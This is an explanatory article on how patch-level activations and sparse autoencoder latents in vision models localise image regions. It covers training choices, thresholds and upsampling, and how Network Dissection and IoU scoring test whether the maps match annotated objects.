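# Patch-level activations that localise meaningful image regions in image classifiers, and how to measure whether they do

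## What does it mean for a patch-level activation to localise something?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "beagle" or "fire engine". To choose the label, the network computes a very large number of intermediate values, many of which correspond to a particular place in the picture. Anyone with access to the network can pick one of these values, read it at every place, and overlay the results on the picture as a coarse heat map. The bright part often falls on something a person would name, such as a dog's head, a wheel or a stretch of grass. Researchers then call the value a dog-head detector, for example, or write that it localises dogs' heads.

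Training rarely includes information about where things are. It uses labels for whole images, captions, or the images alone, so these maps came as a surprise. They also need checking, because nothing in the training procedure determines what a bright region means.

### From an image to a grid of vectors

Much of the recent work studies vision transformers, a design introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. If the image is H by W pixels and each patch is P pixels on a side, there are N = HW/P² patches. For example, a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches, both common sizes, has 14 patches along each side and 196 in all.

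Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns these into a vector, the patch token, and the network adds to it a position embedding, a second learned vector that encodes the patch's place in the grid. The network also puts a class token at the front of the sequence, which doesn't correspond to any patch. This token is meant to summarise the image, and in the original design the final classifying layer takes only the class token as input.

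So 197 token vectors enter the network, and every layer updates all of them while keeping their order. Part of the update, a small network called an MLP, processes each token separately. The other part, self-attention, adds to each token a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens. After a single round of self-attention, the token for the patch in row 3, column 5 can therefore contain information from the opposite corner of the image, even though it still corresponds to the same position on the grid.

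Convolutional networks, the older design, produce the same kind of grid by sliding small filters across the image. The output of one filter at all positions is a channel. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, write f_k(x, y) for the activation of channel k at position (x, y). In two of the networks they adapted, the last convolutional layer had a 14 by 14 grid. One of these, GoogLeNet, had a 7 by 7 grid before they modified it. The values of all channels at one position form a vector much like a patch token, and Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, treat the two as one kind of object.

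The resemblance is limited because convolution is local, while self-attention has no built-in bias toward nearby pixels. A convolutional channel's value at one position depends only on pixels inside a window around it, called the receptive field. In deep layers that window can cover the whole image, as Kim and colleagues point out, although the real influence tends to concentrate in a much smaller area near its centre.

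### Units and activation maps

A unit is any single number that a network, or a tool attached to it, computes at every patch. Examples include a channel of a convolutional network and one coordinate of the patch tokens at a given layer. Papers also use the terms "neuron", "feature" and "concept", though not always with the same meaning.

The activation map of a unit is the set of its values over all patches of one image. In the transformer above, it is a 14 by 14 grid of numbers. The class token also has a value for the unit, but the map omits it because the token doesn't correspond to a patch. To show the map on the photograph, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) enlarges it to the size of the image by interpolating between cells. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each patch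 of the image by the unit's value there, so that inactive patches go dark. The map is coarse either way, because each cell covers 256 pixels and enlarging the map smooths it without adding detail.

How well units match visual concepts depends heavily on which numbers one chooses as units, as Bau and colleagues showed. They took the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, in a version trained to recognise scenes, and applied a random rotation. This yields 256 new units, each a weighted mixture of the old ones. A later layer can undo the rotation, so no information is lost and the network classifies exactly as well as before. Yet the number of distinct visual concepts that matched some unit fell by 80%. Good maps therefore belong to particular directions in a layer's activation space, and a network's accuracy doesn't show whether its units produce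 good maps.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

Even a network's own neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, whereas a monosemantic unit responds to one kind of thing. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in the classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for a property shared by all three and found none. Images synthesised to excite the neuron contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. A polysemantic unit's activation map can pick out a clear region in every photograph even though no one name describes all the regions.

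The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in a tiny network trained to compress five features into two dimensions. When all five features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important, but when each feature was absent from 90% of inputs, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

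A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are almost perpendicular, so the geometry favours large networks. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, activating one feature looks like faintly activating others, but this interference stays low as long as features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues noted that it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents superposition as a hypothesis.

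If a token's vector is the sum of a few directions from a very large set, those directions are better units than the vector's raw coordinates. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite each vector as such a sum. The units it learns, called latents, are often more monosemantic than neurons.

### Two senses of "sparse"

"Sparse" can mean either that few units are active at any one patch or that any one unit is active at few patches. Only the second would give compact maps, but standard SAE training enforces only the first.

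Limiting the number of active latents per token does not ensure that each latent localises a region. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 latents and a limit of eight active latents per token. On a grid of 196 patches, that allows 8 × 196 = 1,568 activations per image. These could come from eight latents that are each active on every patch, or from 1,568 latents that are each active on one patch. Neither pattern picks out a region such as a dog's head.

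Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that the standard SAE training objective does not depend on how patches are arranged in an image. The objective adds up a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty for each patch separately, so shuffling the patch vectors and their codes in the same way leaves the total unchanged. It therefore gives no advantage to a latent that covers a region over one that covers scattered bits of it.

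When compact maps appear, their compactness has to come from the activations of the backbone, the trained vision network under study. There is good reason to expect some compactness. Similar activations tend to get similar codes, and Mencattini and colleagues found that nearby patches have more similar activations than distant ones at every layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels.

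But latents vary widely in how compact their maps are. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that early-layer latents often activate on only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one. Fel and colleagues, by contrast, found three latents that fire across the whole dataset and track whether a token lies on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the grid. Whether a map is compact depends on the latent and the backbone, so one has to check each time.

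### Unit maps and class activation maps

Readers who have met heat maps of image classifiers before have probably met a different kind. A class activation map shows which regions count towards a chosen output, such as "palace". Zhou and colleagues built theirs for networks whose final layer adds up each unit's map over all positions, multiplies the total by a weight for the class, and sums over units. Because these are all sums, one can do them in the other order and get a score for every position:

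$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c \, f_k(x,y)$$

Here $f_k$ is the map of unit k and $w_k^c$ is the weight of that unit for class c. Summing $M_c$ over all positions gives the class score, apart from a constant.

In the formula, a class activation map is a weighted sum of unit maps. For a single photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues show that the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part and the map for "palace" the flat lower part. Both are built from the same unit maps with different weights. A unit can therefore have a crisp map but a weight of zero for every class, in which case we learn nothing about the decision from its map. A crisp class activation map also does not imply that any single unit in the sum has a crisp map or a nameable meaning.

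### Four claims in one sentence

"This unit localises a dog's head" is a short sentence that can contain four claims:

- Overlap: in a given image, the patches where the unit is active are the patches that show the dog's head.
- Coherence: across images, the regions that the unit marks show the same kind of thing.
- Evidence: the pixels of the head are what made the unit active.
- Use: the classifier's output depends on the unit.

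Coherence, evidence and use each need a separate test. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves, including one for each property. They collected the real images that activate the neurons most, which bears on coherence. They also tested the neurons on synthetic images, where the experimenter controls what is present, which bears on evidence. Finally, they traced which later neurons draw on the curve detectors, which bears on use. Few units have been studied this thoroughly since.

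Latents can easily show overlap without coherence. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) describes latents that activate on the same row or column of the patch grid whether the image shows cockatoos, a golf cart or a volcano. Shuffling the image's patches moves the content but not the band of activation. In a collection of portraits, a latent that activates on the upper rows would overlap with heads fairly well.

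Overlap without evidence is harder to spot. In an invented example, 14 patches of a photograph show the head of a dog on a lead. A unit is active on 12 patches, 11 of them on the head, so the map fits by any reasonable standard. If we cover the head with a grey rectangle and run the network again, the unit's average activation on those 12 patches only drops from 5.0 to 4.7. If we instead leave the head visible and cover the lead and the hand holding it at the edge of the picture, the activation drops to 0.2. The unit responds to the lead, and self-attention has moved that information into the tokens at the dog's head.

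Looking at more photographs might not expose the mistake. If nearly every lead in the dataset has a dog at the end of it, the unit's top-activating images will show dogs' heads, and coherence will seem to hold as well. A photograph of a dog without a lead, or of a goat on a lead, would reveal the error.

In real models, an activation can peak on one patch while the image evidence for it lies elsewhere. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, report a latent named "Despair" that peaks on a patch of bare floor, although the evidence for it is spilled pills elsewhere in the image. Whole patch tokens can also carry information from outside their own patch. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) showed that some patch tokens with unusually large values hold more information about the whole image than ordinary ones do, and less about their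 own patch. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, trace this in DINOv2 to patch tokens taking in information from the class token. Blocking that path reduced the average size of the affected tokens by 76%.

Whether the model uses an activation is a separate question, because a unit can be active everywhere without affecting the model's output. *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering* (Lyu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. Of some 65,000 latents in its image encoder, ten were among the 20 most active on every image. Setting those ten to zero barely changed accuracy (84.7% against 84.6%), while setting the latents specific to each image to zero reduced it to 63.1%. The same test can be applied to image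 classifiers.

A latent can also depend on an object without being active on it. Fel and colleagues attached a linear classifier to DINOv2 and ranked its latents by their contribution to each class. For classes including rabbits, foxes and cats, the top three regularly included what they call an "Elsewhere" latent. It is active on the patches around the animal but not on the animal itself, and it stops being active when the animal is removed from the picture. A score based only on overlap with the animal would discard this latent, even though the classifier uses it to recognise the animal.

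## How are sparse patch-level units learned and turned into maps?

Researchers run a fixed backbone over a large image collection, keep the patch tokens from one layer, and train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on them. They then make activation maps by running images through the backbone and the trained SAE.

### Storing the tokens

*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) used 12-layer vision transformers, including CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The team saved the layer-11 patch tokens to disk as 32-bit numbers. ImageNet, the standard classification dataset, has about 1.2 million training images. At 196 patches per image, that gives about 235 million vectors, which take up about 720 gigabytes at 768 numbers per vector.

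They trained each SAE on 100 million such vectors, after subtracting the mean vector and scaling every vector to length one. Without the scaling, training would mostly reward accurate reconstruction of the few patch tokens with unusually large values.

Training usually discards the order of the patches. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) first shuffles the patch tokens so that neighbouring patches don't arrive together, and restores their order only when computing maps.

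Studies differ in how they treat the class token. Stevens and colleagues left it out, while Lim and colleagues trained on it together with the patch tokens. There is some reason to separate it from the patch tokens. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* that few latents are active on CLIP's class token in early layers and many more from about layer six or seven, whereas patch tokens have hundreds of active latents throughout. *From Activation to Intervention* uses a separate, smaller SAE for class tokens.

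### Encoder, sparse code and decoder

Stevens and colleagues use the standard form of SAE, which takes one token at a time and makes two calculations:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the patch token, a vector of d numbers. The vector $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ starts out as roughly the average token, and subtracting it leaves what is distinctive about this patch. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has n rows, one per latent. Multiplying a row by the centred token gives a number that is large when the two point in the same direction. The encoder bias $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ then raises or lowers that number, so a latent with a strongly negative bias needs a close match to become active. ReLU replaces every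 negative result with zero.

The result, $\mathbf{z}$, is the sparse code. It has n entries, far more than d, but most are zero. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per latent. The decoder multiplies each column by its latent's activation, sums the results, and adds back $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ to give $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, an approximation of the original token.

Each latent therefore has an encoder row, which determines where its map is bright, and a decoder column, which determines what it contributes to the reconstruction. Training does not force these two vectors to match.

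The loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the token and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all the activations multiplied by a constant λ. The aim is to have few active latents, but their number, called L0, changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't work on it directly. Stevens and colleagues therefore train with L1 and use L0 to compare the finished SAEs. They also rescale each decoder column to length one after every update. Otherwise the SAE could halve all its activations and double its columns, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser.

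The number of active latents and the reconstruction error both depend strongly on λ. Lim and colleagues tried three values on class tokens from a larger CLIP model. With λ at zero, the reconstruction was almost perfect, but more than 17,500 latents were active per token. At 0.00008, 29 were active. At 0.0008, fewer than six were active, and the reconstruction error was 2.7 times as high as at 0.00008.

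The L1 penalty also changes the values in the map. Suppose a token differs from the average only by s along one latent's direction. The loss for an activation a is then (s − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 1, a patch with s = 4 should get an activation of 3.5, and a patch with s = 0.4 should get zero. The penalty therefore lowers activations across the map and sets the weakest to zero, which may remove patches that an object only partly fills.

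No formula gives the right λ. Stevens and colleagues chose theirs, along with the learning rate, by inspecting the resulting latents. This is reasonable, but it means they selected for meaningful-looking units before any test began.

### PatchSAE

Lim and colleagues trained their SAE, PatchSAE, on the tokens output by layer 11 of CLIP ViT-B/16, which has 12 layers, 16-pixel patches and 768-dimensional tokens. PatchSAE has 64 latents for each token dimension, or 49,152 in total. They trained it on ImageNet with an L1 penalty, after which about 149 latents, or 0.3% of the total, were active per token on average.

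To score a whole image, they count the patches where a latent is active, meaning its activation exceeds 0.2. Summing these counts over all images in a class or dataset gives the latent's score for that class or dataset.

Lim and colleagues then collect the images that activate each latent most, called reference images, and use them to judge what the latent responds to. They are inconsistent about how they rank these images. In the main text, they use an image-level score, defined as the patch count, but in a figure caption they use the latent's mean activation over all patches.

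The two rules can pick different images. Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 on three patches of one image and 0.3 on 40 patches of another. Ranking by patch count places the second image higher, 40 to 3. Ranking by mean activation places the first higher, because its activations add up to 30 and the second image's to 12. Ranking by patch count suits latents for things that cover large areas, such as grass, but it can miss the images in which a small part, such as an eye, activates its latent most strongly. OSU NLP Group's *Package saev*, the documentation for the code of Stevens and colleagues, describes a third rule, which finds the individual patches with the highest activation and shows the images they come from.

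Four statistics help to sort the latents. Activated frequency is the share of images in which the latent has a positive activation, and mean activation is its average over those images. Label entropy describes how widely the reference images are spread over ImageNet's classes. If $s_c$ is the latent's total activation on reference images of class c, then

$$p_c = \frac{s_c}{\sum_{c'} s_{c'}}, \qquad H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

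An entropy of zero means that all the reference images have the same label. If the activation is spread evenly over ten classes, the entropy is log 10, or about 2.3. The last statistic, label standard deviation, is useful because related ImageNet classes have nearby label numbers. A latent for dogs in general should have a high entropy but a low standard deviation, because the many breeds have nearby numbers. A latent for the colour blue should have high values for both.

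Low entropy is evidence that a latent's images belong together, but it doesn't show where in those images the latent activates. A latent for dogs' noses and one for dogs' leads could have the same entropy.

Lim and colleagues use the darkened images described earlier as soft masks to show where a latent is active. Their main example compares two pictures labelled "hen" that differ in style and background. From the ten highest-scoring latents for each picture, they chose three that they could interpret. One is active on the bird in both pictures, and its reference images show hens. The other two, which respond to yellow and to netting, are each active in only one picture. The comparison illustrates a latent shared across domains, but it doesn't show how common such latents are, because it uses one pair of pictures and hand-picked latents.

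### Other ways to make the code sparse

A TopK SAE sets the number of active latents directly, rather than controlling it indirectly through an L1 penalty. *SPG* (2026), a method for detecting anomalies in images, uses a TopK SAE whose encoder keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. This avoids the shrinkage in activations that an L1 penalty causes.

TopK keeps only the k highest-valued latents on each patch, so whether a latent is active there also depends on the values of the others. If k is 8, a latent for fur is active on a patch where it ranks eighth but not on the next patch, where it ranks ninth, even if the encoder gives it the same value on both. A hole in the map may therefore mean that the patch contains many other things.

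A fixed k also allots the same number of latents to a patch of empty sky as to a patch of crowded street, but patches seem to differ in how many they need. In the SAEs that Joseph and colleagues trained with an L1 penalty, 300 to 700 latents were active per patch token, with more near the centre of the image than at the edges. The same kind of SAE on GPT-2, a language model, had only 20 to 50 per token.

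BatchTopK lets the number of active units vary between patches by applying the limit to a whole batch. With B patches, it keeps the B × k largest values wherever they occur, so k becomes an average per patch. The map for one picture shouldn't depend on which other pictures are in the batch, so the usual solution is to replace the ranking after training with a fixed threshold that gives about the same sparsity.

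JumpReLU instead learns a separate threshold for each latent. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged, so the number of active latents can vary and their values are not shrunk as they are under L1.

Matryoshka SAEs change the reconstruction term. They arrange the latents in a fixed order and add up the error for several nested sets:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \sum_j \big\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:l_j} - \mathbf{x}\big\|_2^2$$

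where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:l_j}$ is the reconstruction from the first $l_j$ latents alone. The smallest set has to reconstruct every token as well as it can without help, which encourages its latents to represent broad categories. Later latents then add detail. One can combine this with any of the sparsity rules above.

The choice of rule may also affect whether retraining an SAE produces the same latents. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied language models in which a single direction accounts for most of the variance in the activations. A TopK SAE can reconstruct that direction equally well from many different combinations of latents, and each training run settled on a different combination. In GPT-2, only 6.4% of the 50 latents with the largest effect on the model had a close match in another run. Adding an L1 penalty, which favours one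 well-aligned latent over several poorly aligned ones, raised the figure to 94.9%. Vision transformers also have tokens with unusually large values, so the problem could well arise there, but Delisle and Tan did not test any.

### CFM: smoothing the tokens first

*CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) combines BatchTopK with a Matryoshka loss. Its SAE has 8,192 latents, a sixth as many as PatchSAE, and allows an average of 12 active latents per patch. Each training batch contains 16,268 patches from 83 images, so the SAE keeps the 195,216 largest activations in the batch. The Matryoshka loss uses six nested sets of latents, the smallest with about 65.

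The backbone is again CLIP ViT-B/16, but Wittenmayer and colleagues modify its tokens before passing them to the SAE. CLIP's patch tokens are noisy, and two patches of the same object can have rather different vectors. To reduce the noise, they use CLIP-DINOiser, an existing method that uses information from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. DINO's tokens tend to be similar for patches of the same object or material. The similarity between two patches is called their affinity.

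It would be slow to run DINO on every picture. A small convolutional layer therefore learns to predict, from CLIP's own tokens, which pairs of patches have a DINO affinity above 0.2. Training this layer took only 1,000 images. The method then replaces each patch's vector $F_p$ with a weighted average over the whole image:

$$F_p^{+} = \frac{\sum_q A_{pq} F_q}{\sum_q A_{pq}}$$

where $A_{pq}$ is the predicted affinity between patches p and q. Suppose a dog covers 30 patches, and the affinities are close to one within the dog and close to zero elsewhere. All 30 patches then end up with nearly the same vector, and the SAE gives them nearly the same code. A latent that is active on one of them will be active on all of them.

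This is an effective way to get whole, smooth regions, and unlike methods that add a spatial penalty in training, it doesn't change the SAE's loss. When Wittenmayer and colleagues left the smoothing out, their system's average score on eight segmentation benchmarks fell from 41.4 to 28.3. But the smoothing also changes what a map means, because the outline of the dog now depends on DINO's grouping of patches as well as what CLIP computed at each one. And since every vector is now an average over many patches, an active patch is weaker evidence that the important pixels lie inside it.

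The Matryoshka loss can make later latents harder to name. Wittenmayer and colleagues name a latent by finding the word whose CLIP text vector lies closest to the latent's decoder column. This works for the broad latents that come first. But a later latent represents only what the earlier ones left out, so its column can be misleading by itself. For one latent that responds to baked potatoes, the closest word was "Inspiron", a brand of laptop. Wittenmayer and colleagues got a sensible name by adding the columns of its parent latents, such as the one for potatoes. They treat one latent as another's parent if it is active on at least 75% of the patches where the other is active, weighted by activation strength.

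### Neurons and matrix factorisation as alternatives

One can also map the backbone's own neurons without further training, but there are only 768 per token in a model of this size, and most are polysemantic. Nearly all of them also have a non-zero value at every patch, so a neuron's map doesn't mark a region until someone picks a threshold. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, raters who didn't know which was which judged latents easier to interpret than neurons at every layer. Part of the advantage of SAEs is that they have more units. Joseph and colleagues found that 10–15% of both latents and neurons could steer CLIP's output. But in a sample of a quarter of the units at layer 11, latents could steer it towards about 550 words in a vocabulary of 5,000, and neurons towards only about 50.

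Matrix factorisation, an older method, stacks the activation vectors of many patches into a large matrix and approximates it as the product of two smaller ones. The first contains the amount of each component at each patch, which gives a map for each component, and the second contains each component's direction. The common non-negative version requires every entry to be zero or more. This suits convolutional channels after a ReLU, but not the tokens of a vision transformer, which have many negative values. Matrix factorisation also tends to produce few components, often for the images of a single class, and requires solving another small optimisation problem for each new picture. An SAE can have many more latents than the token has dimensions, as superposition would require, and its encoder handles a new picture in one step.

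### Choices that alter a map before anyone scores it

The first of these is the layer the SAE is trained on. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs on layers 2, 5, 8 and 11 of the same CLIP model and looked at a patch in a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. At layer 11, the three most active latents responded to the bridge itself. At layers 5 and 8, they responded to its triangular shape, and at layer 2 they were hard to interpret.

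Early latents can also depend on how the image aligns with the patch grid. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a first-layer latent that responds to L-shaped corners only when the corner lies within a single patch. By layer 5 of the same model, one latent responds to the foreheads of many different animals. Mapping objects or parts therefore requires later layers, where self-attention has had more opportunity to move information between patches.

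Most scores depend on a threshold to turn the map's numbers into a mask, which either includes or excludes each pixel. PatchSAE uses a fixed threshold of 0.2. For their mask scores, Wittenmayer and colleagues instead keep the most active pixels that together hold 90% of the map's activation. For example, a latent might be active on eight patches with values of 6, 5, 4, 3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The fixed threshold keeps all eight patches, while the 90% rule keeps only the first four. If the object covers exactly those four, the same latent gets an IoU of 0.5 with the fixed threshold and 1.0 with the 90% rule.

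Even within one paper, the rule for which activations count can vary with the purpose. Wittenmayer and colleagues apply BatchTopK's fixed threshold when they look for parent and child latents, but not when they train a classifier on the latents, so some weak activations count in only one of the two analyses.

The last step is upsampling, which means enlarging the map to the size of the image. The simplest way is to copy each value to all 256 pixels of its patch. Stevens and colleagues did this to display the output of a segmentation model built on patch tokens. They scored the output after upsampling it with bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighbouring values.

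The two methods give different areas. Suppose a latent is active on only one patch. Copying marks 256 pixels. Bilinear interpolation spreads the activation halfway into the neighbouring patches. A cut-off just above zero then marks about 1,000 pixels, while a cut-off at half the maximum marks about 157. For small parts such as eyes and beaks, this difference can easily determine whether a map appears to match.

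Wittenmayer and colleagues also tried AnyUp, a trained upsampler that uses the original picture to place edges. They applied it directly to the latent activations, so every pixel gets its own sparse code. The maps look much sharper, but that sharpness comes from the upsampler and the picture, not from the latent. The average segmentation score rose only slightly, from 41.3 to 41.9.

A larger input image also gives a finer grid. *From Activation to Intervention* resizes images to 256 by 256 pixels, which gives 256 patches instead of 196.

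### Dead latents and rare latents

During training, some latents stop activating on any input. These dead latents have no maps, and they are hard to revive because a latent with zero activation normally receives no gradient and so cannot improve.

PatchSAE uses ghost gradients, which give dead latents an artificial training signal. CFM adds a second loss term, in which any latent that has been inactive for the last ten million samples helps to reconstruct whatever the other latents missed. Fewer than ten of CFM's 8,192 latents were dead at the end of training. The number depends heavily on the sparsity budget, as Wittenmayer and colleagues found when they varied it and measured the results on ImageNet:

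| Active latents per patch | Variance left unexplained | Dead latents out of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18.7% | 1,266 |
| 12 | 14.8% | 6 |
| 32 | 10.8% | 2 |
| 64 | 7.8% | 10 |
| 128 | 4.3% | 159 |
| 256 | 1.2% | 2,453 |

Reconstruction improves as more latents are active per patch, but the number of dead latents is lowest when an intermediate number are active. Low reconstruction error therefore doesn't reliably indicate how many usable maps an SAE will provide. Doubling the dictionary to about 16,000 latents, with 12 active per patch, left 472 dead.

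Rare latents are a less clear-cut problem. Lim and colleagues plotted how often each latent is active against how strongly, and found that most fell into two groups. Most of the latents they could interpret were in the group that was active often and strongly. Many in the other group, which was active rarely and weakly, had high label entropy and no obvious meaning.

A latent that rarely activates isn't necessarily faulty, however, because a latent for a rare thing should activate rarely. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) found that almost no latents in SAEs for DINOv2 were dead but the great majority were seldom active, as expected of a sparse code. Human raters also scored CFM's rarer latents slightly higher than its more common ones.

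Such a latent is easy to misread on a dataset with few images related to what it responds to, because some images always rank highest. Lim and colleagues describe a latent whose ImageNet reference images show hockey and skating. On a flower dataset and a pet dataset, its top images had no clear connection to hockey or skating, and its mean activation was low. On a food dataset, the mean was higher, and the top images included a dish with a hockey game in the background.

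## Do the maps match annotated objects and parts?

The most direct way to check a map is to measure how well it agrees with a mask, a human annotation of the pixels that belong to an object, part or material. Bau and colleagues did this on a large scale in 2017 with a method called Network Dissection. Later work averages over different things and tests different units, but mostly keeps the same measure, intersection over union (IoU).

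### Network Dissection

Bau and colleagues needed masks for many kinds of things, so they combined five existing datasets into one, called Broden. It has labels for 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. They merged synonyms and dropped positional distinctions such as "left" and "front". One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

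The method runs all of these images through the network and treats each unit as if it were a program for finding one kind of thing:

1. Collect the unit's values at every position in every image, and find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of them exceed.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the mask, and mark the pixels that reach the threshold.
3. For each concept in Broden, count the pixels that are both marked and inside the mask, and divide by the number that are either. Both counts run over the whole dataset.
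4. If the IoU for the best-matching concept is above 0.04, call the unit a detector for that concept.

On a 14 by 14 grid, the top 0.5% averages about one patch per image, but the patches can be concentrated in a few images. A unit could exceed its threshold on 20 patches of one image and on none in the next 19.

To see what IoU measures, take a single image in which a unit is active on 20 patches and an object covers 30, with 15 patches in common. The two regions together cover 20 + 30 − 15 = 35 patches, so the IoU is 15/35, or 0.43. Precision, the share of the active patches that lie on the object, is 15/20 = 0.75. Recall, the share of the object that the unit covers, is 15/30 = 0.50. F1, which combines precision and recall, is

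$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.50}{0.75 + 0.50} = 0.60$$

For a single pair of regions, F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two scores rank maps in the same order. Some later papers report a normalised version of F1 instead.

Very different maps can have the same IoU. If an object covers 30 patches, a unit active on 13 of them and nowhere else scores 13/30 = 0.43, even though it misses more than half of the object. A unit active on the whole object and 40 other patches scores 30/70, which is also 0.43. It therefore helps to report precision and recall alongside IoU, especially when the score is low.

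Adding up the counts over the whole dataset makes the test stricter. If the unit in the example is also active on 20 patches of a second image, which doesn't contain the object, the total overlap is still 15 patches, but the total area grows to 55 and the IoU falls from 0.43 to 0.27. A unit for bicycle wheels would therefore score lower if it were also active on dinner plates. Bau and colleagues leave an image out only if it has no labels of the relevant category, because a missing label there might just mean that nobody annotated the image for that category.

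### What Network Dissection found

The main result for each network is the number of different concepts with at least one detector. In the last convolutional layer, this number was highest for ResNet, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained to recognise scenes had detectors for more concepts than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen involves recognising the things in it. Colour and texture detectors dominated the early layers of AlexNet, and more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the last convolutional layer.

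Bau and colleagues also tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, from 256 to 768 units, and replaced the layers after it with a simple average. Accuracy changed by only half a percentage point, but many more concepts had detectors. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added detectors for few new concepts.

One network, trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs, provides a check on the method because its input contained no colour. If the matches were mostly due to chance, it should have had about as many colour detectors as the other networks, but it had almost none.

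In the rotation experiment described earlier, AlexNet's units still matched a fifth as many concepts after the rotation as before. This also gives a rough idea of how many matches to expect from arbitrary directions in the same layer when the method can choose among more than a thousand concepts for each direction.

Bau and colleagues then asked people whether the labels were right. Raters saw 15 images for each unit in an AlexNet trained on scenes, with the most active regions highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of those regions. In the last convolutional layer, raters agreed with a description from an earlier human study for 194 of 256 units. For those units, raters accepted 71% of the labels from Network Dissection and 91% of the descriptions written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

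### Is 0.04 too low?

An IoU of 0.04 is low, but it can describe very different units. If a unit and a concept cover the same total area, only 7.7% of the unit's marked pixels lie on the concept, and calling the unit a detector is hard to justify. A unit that marks only the concept but covers just 4% of it has the same IoU, and there is a much better reason to name that unit after the concept.

The threshold is low partly because the 0.5% rule limits how high a unit can score. Colours are the clearest example. Every pixel in Broden has one of 11 colour labels, so an average colour covers about 9% of all pixels. A unit that marks 0.5% of pixels and is never wrong about that colour would get an IoU of about 0.005/0.09, or 0.055. If a colour covers more than 12.5% of pixels, no unit can reach the 0.04 threshold for it. The same limit affects any common concept, while a unit can in principle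 score close to 1 for a rare one. Comparing IoU values from Network Dissection between concepts therefore requires knowing how common each concept is.

Bau and colleagues defend the threshold by reporting that changing it alters the number of detectors in every network but not how the networks rank. This is a good defence of their comparisons between networks, the main purpose of the method, but it doesn't support claims about a single unit. The ranking can be stable even if many of the units counted are poor detectors, as long as these make up a similar proportion in every network.

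Some of the displayed units clearly respond to more than one kind of thing. One unit in GoogLeNet is active on both horses and dogs, and another on both white ellipsoids and jet aircraft. Each unit receives only its best-matching label, so the label "horse" would leave out the first unit's response to dogs. Testing whether a unit is selective requires looking at everything it marks, including the parts that don't fit its label.

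### Dependence on the label set

A unit can only match a concept that someone has annotated. Bau and colleagues note that a unit gets a low score if it responds to something people would recognise but that is missing from Broden. They give this as the reason for the weak results in the first layer, where Broden's colours and textures weren't enough to describe most of the units that people could.

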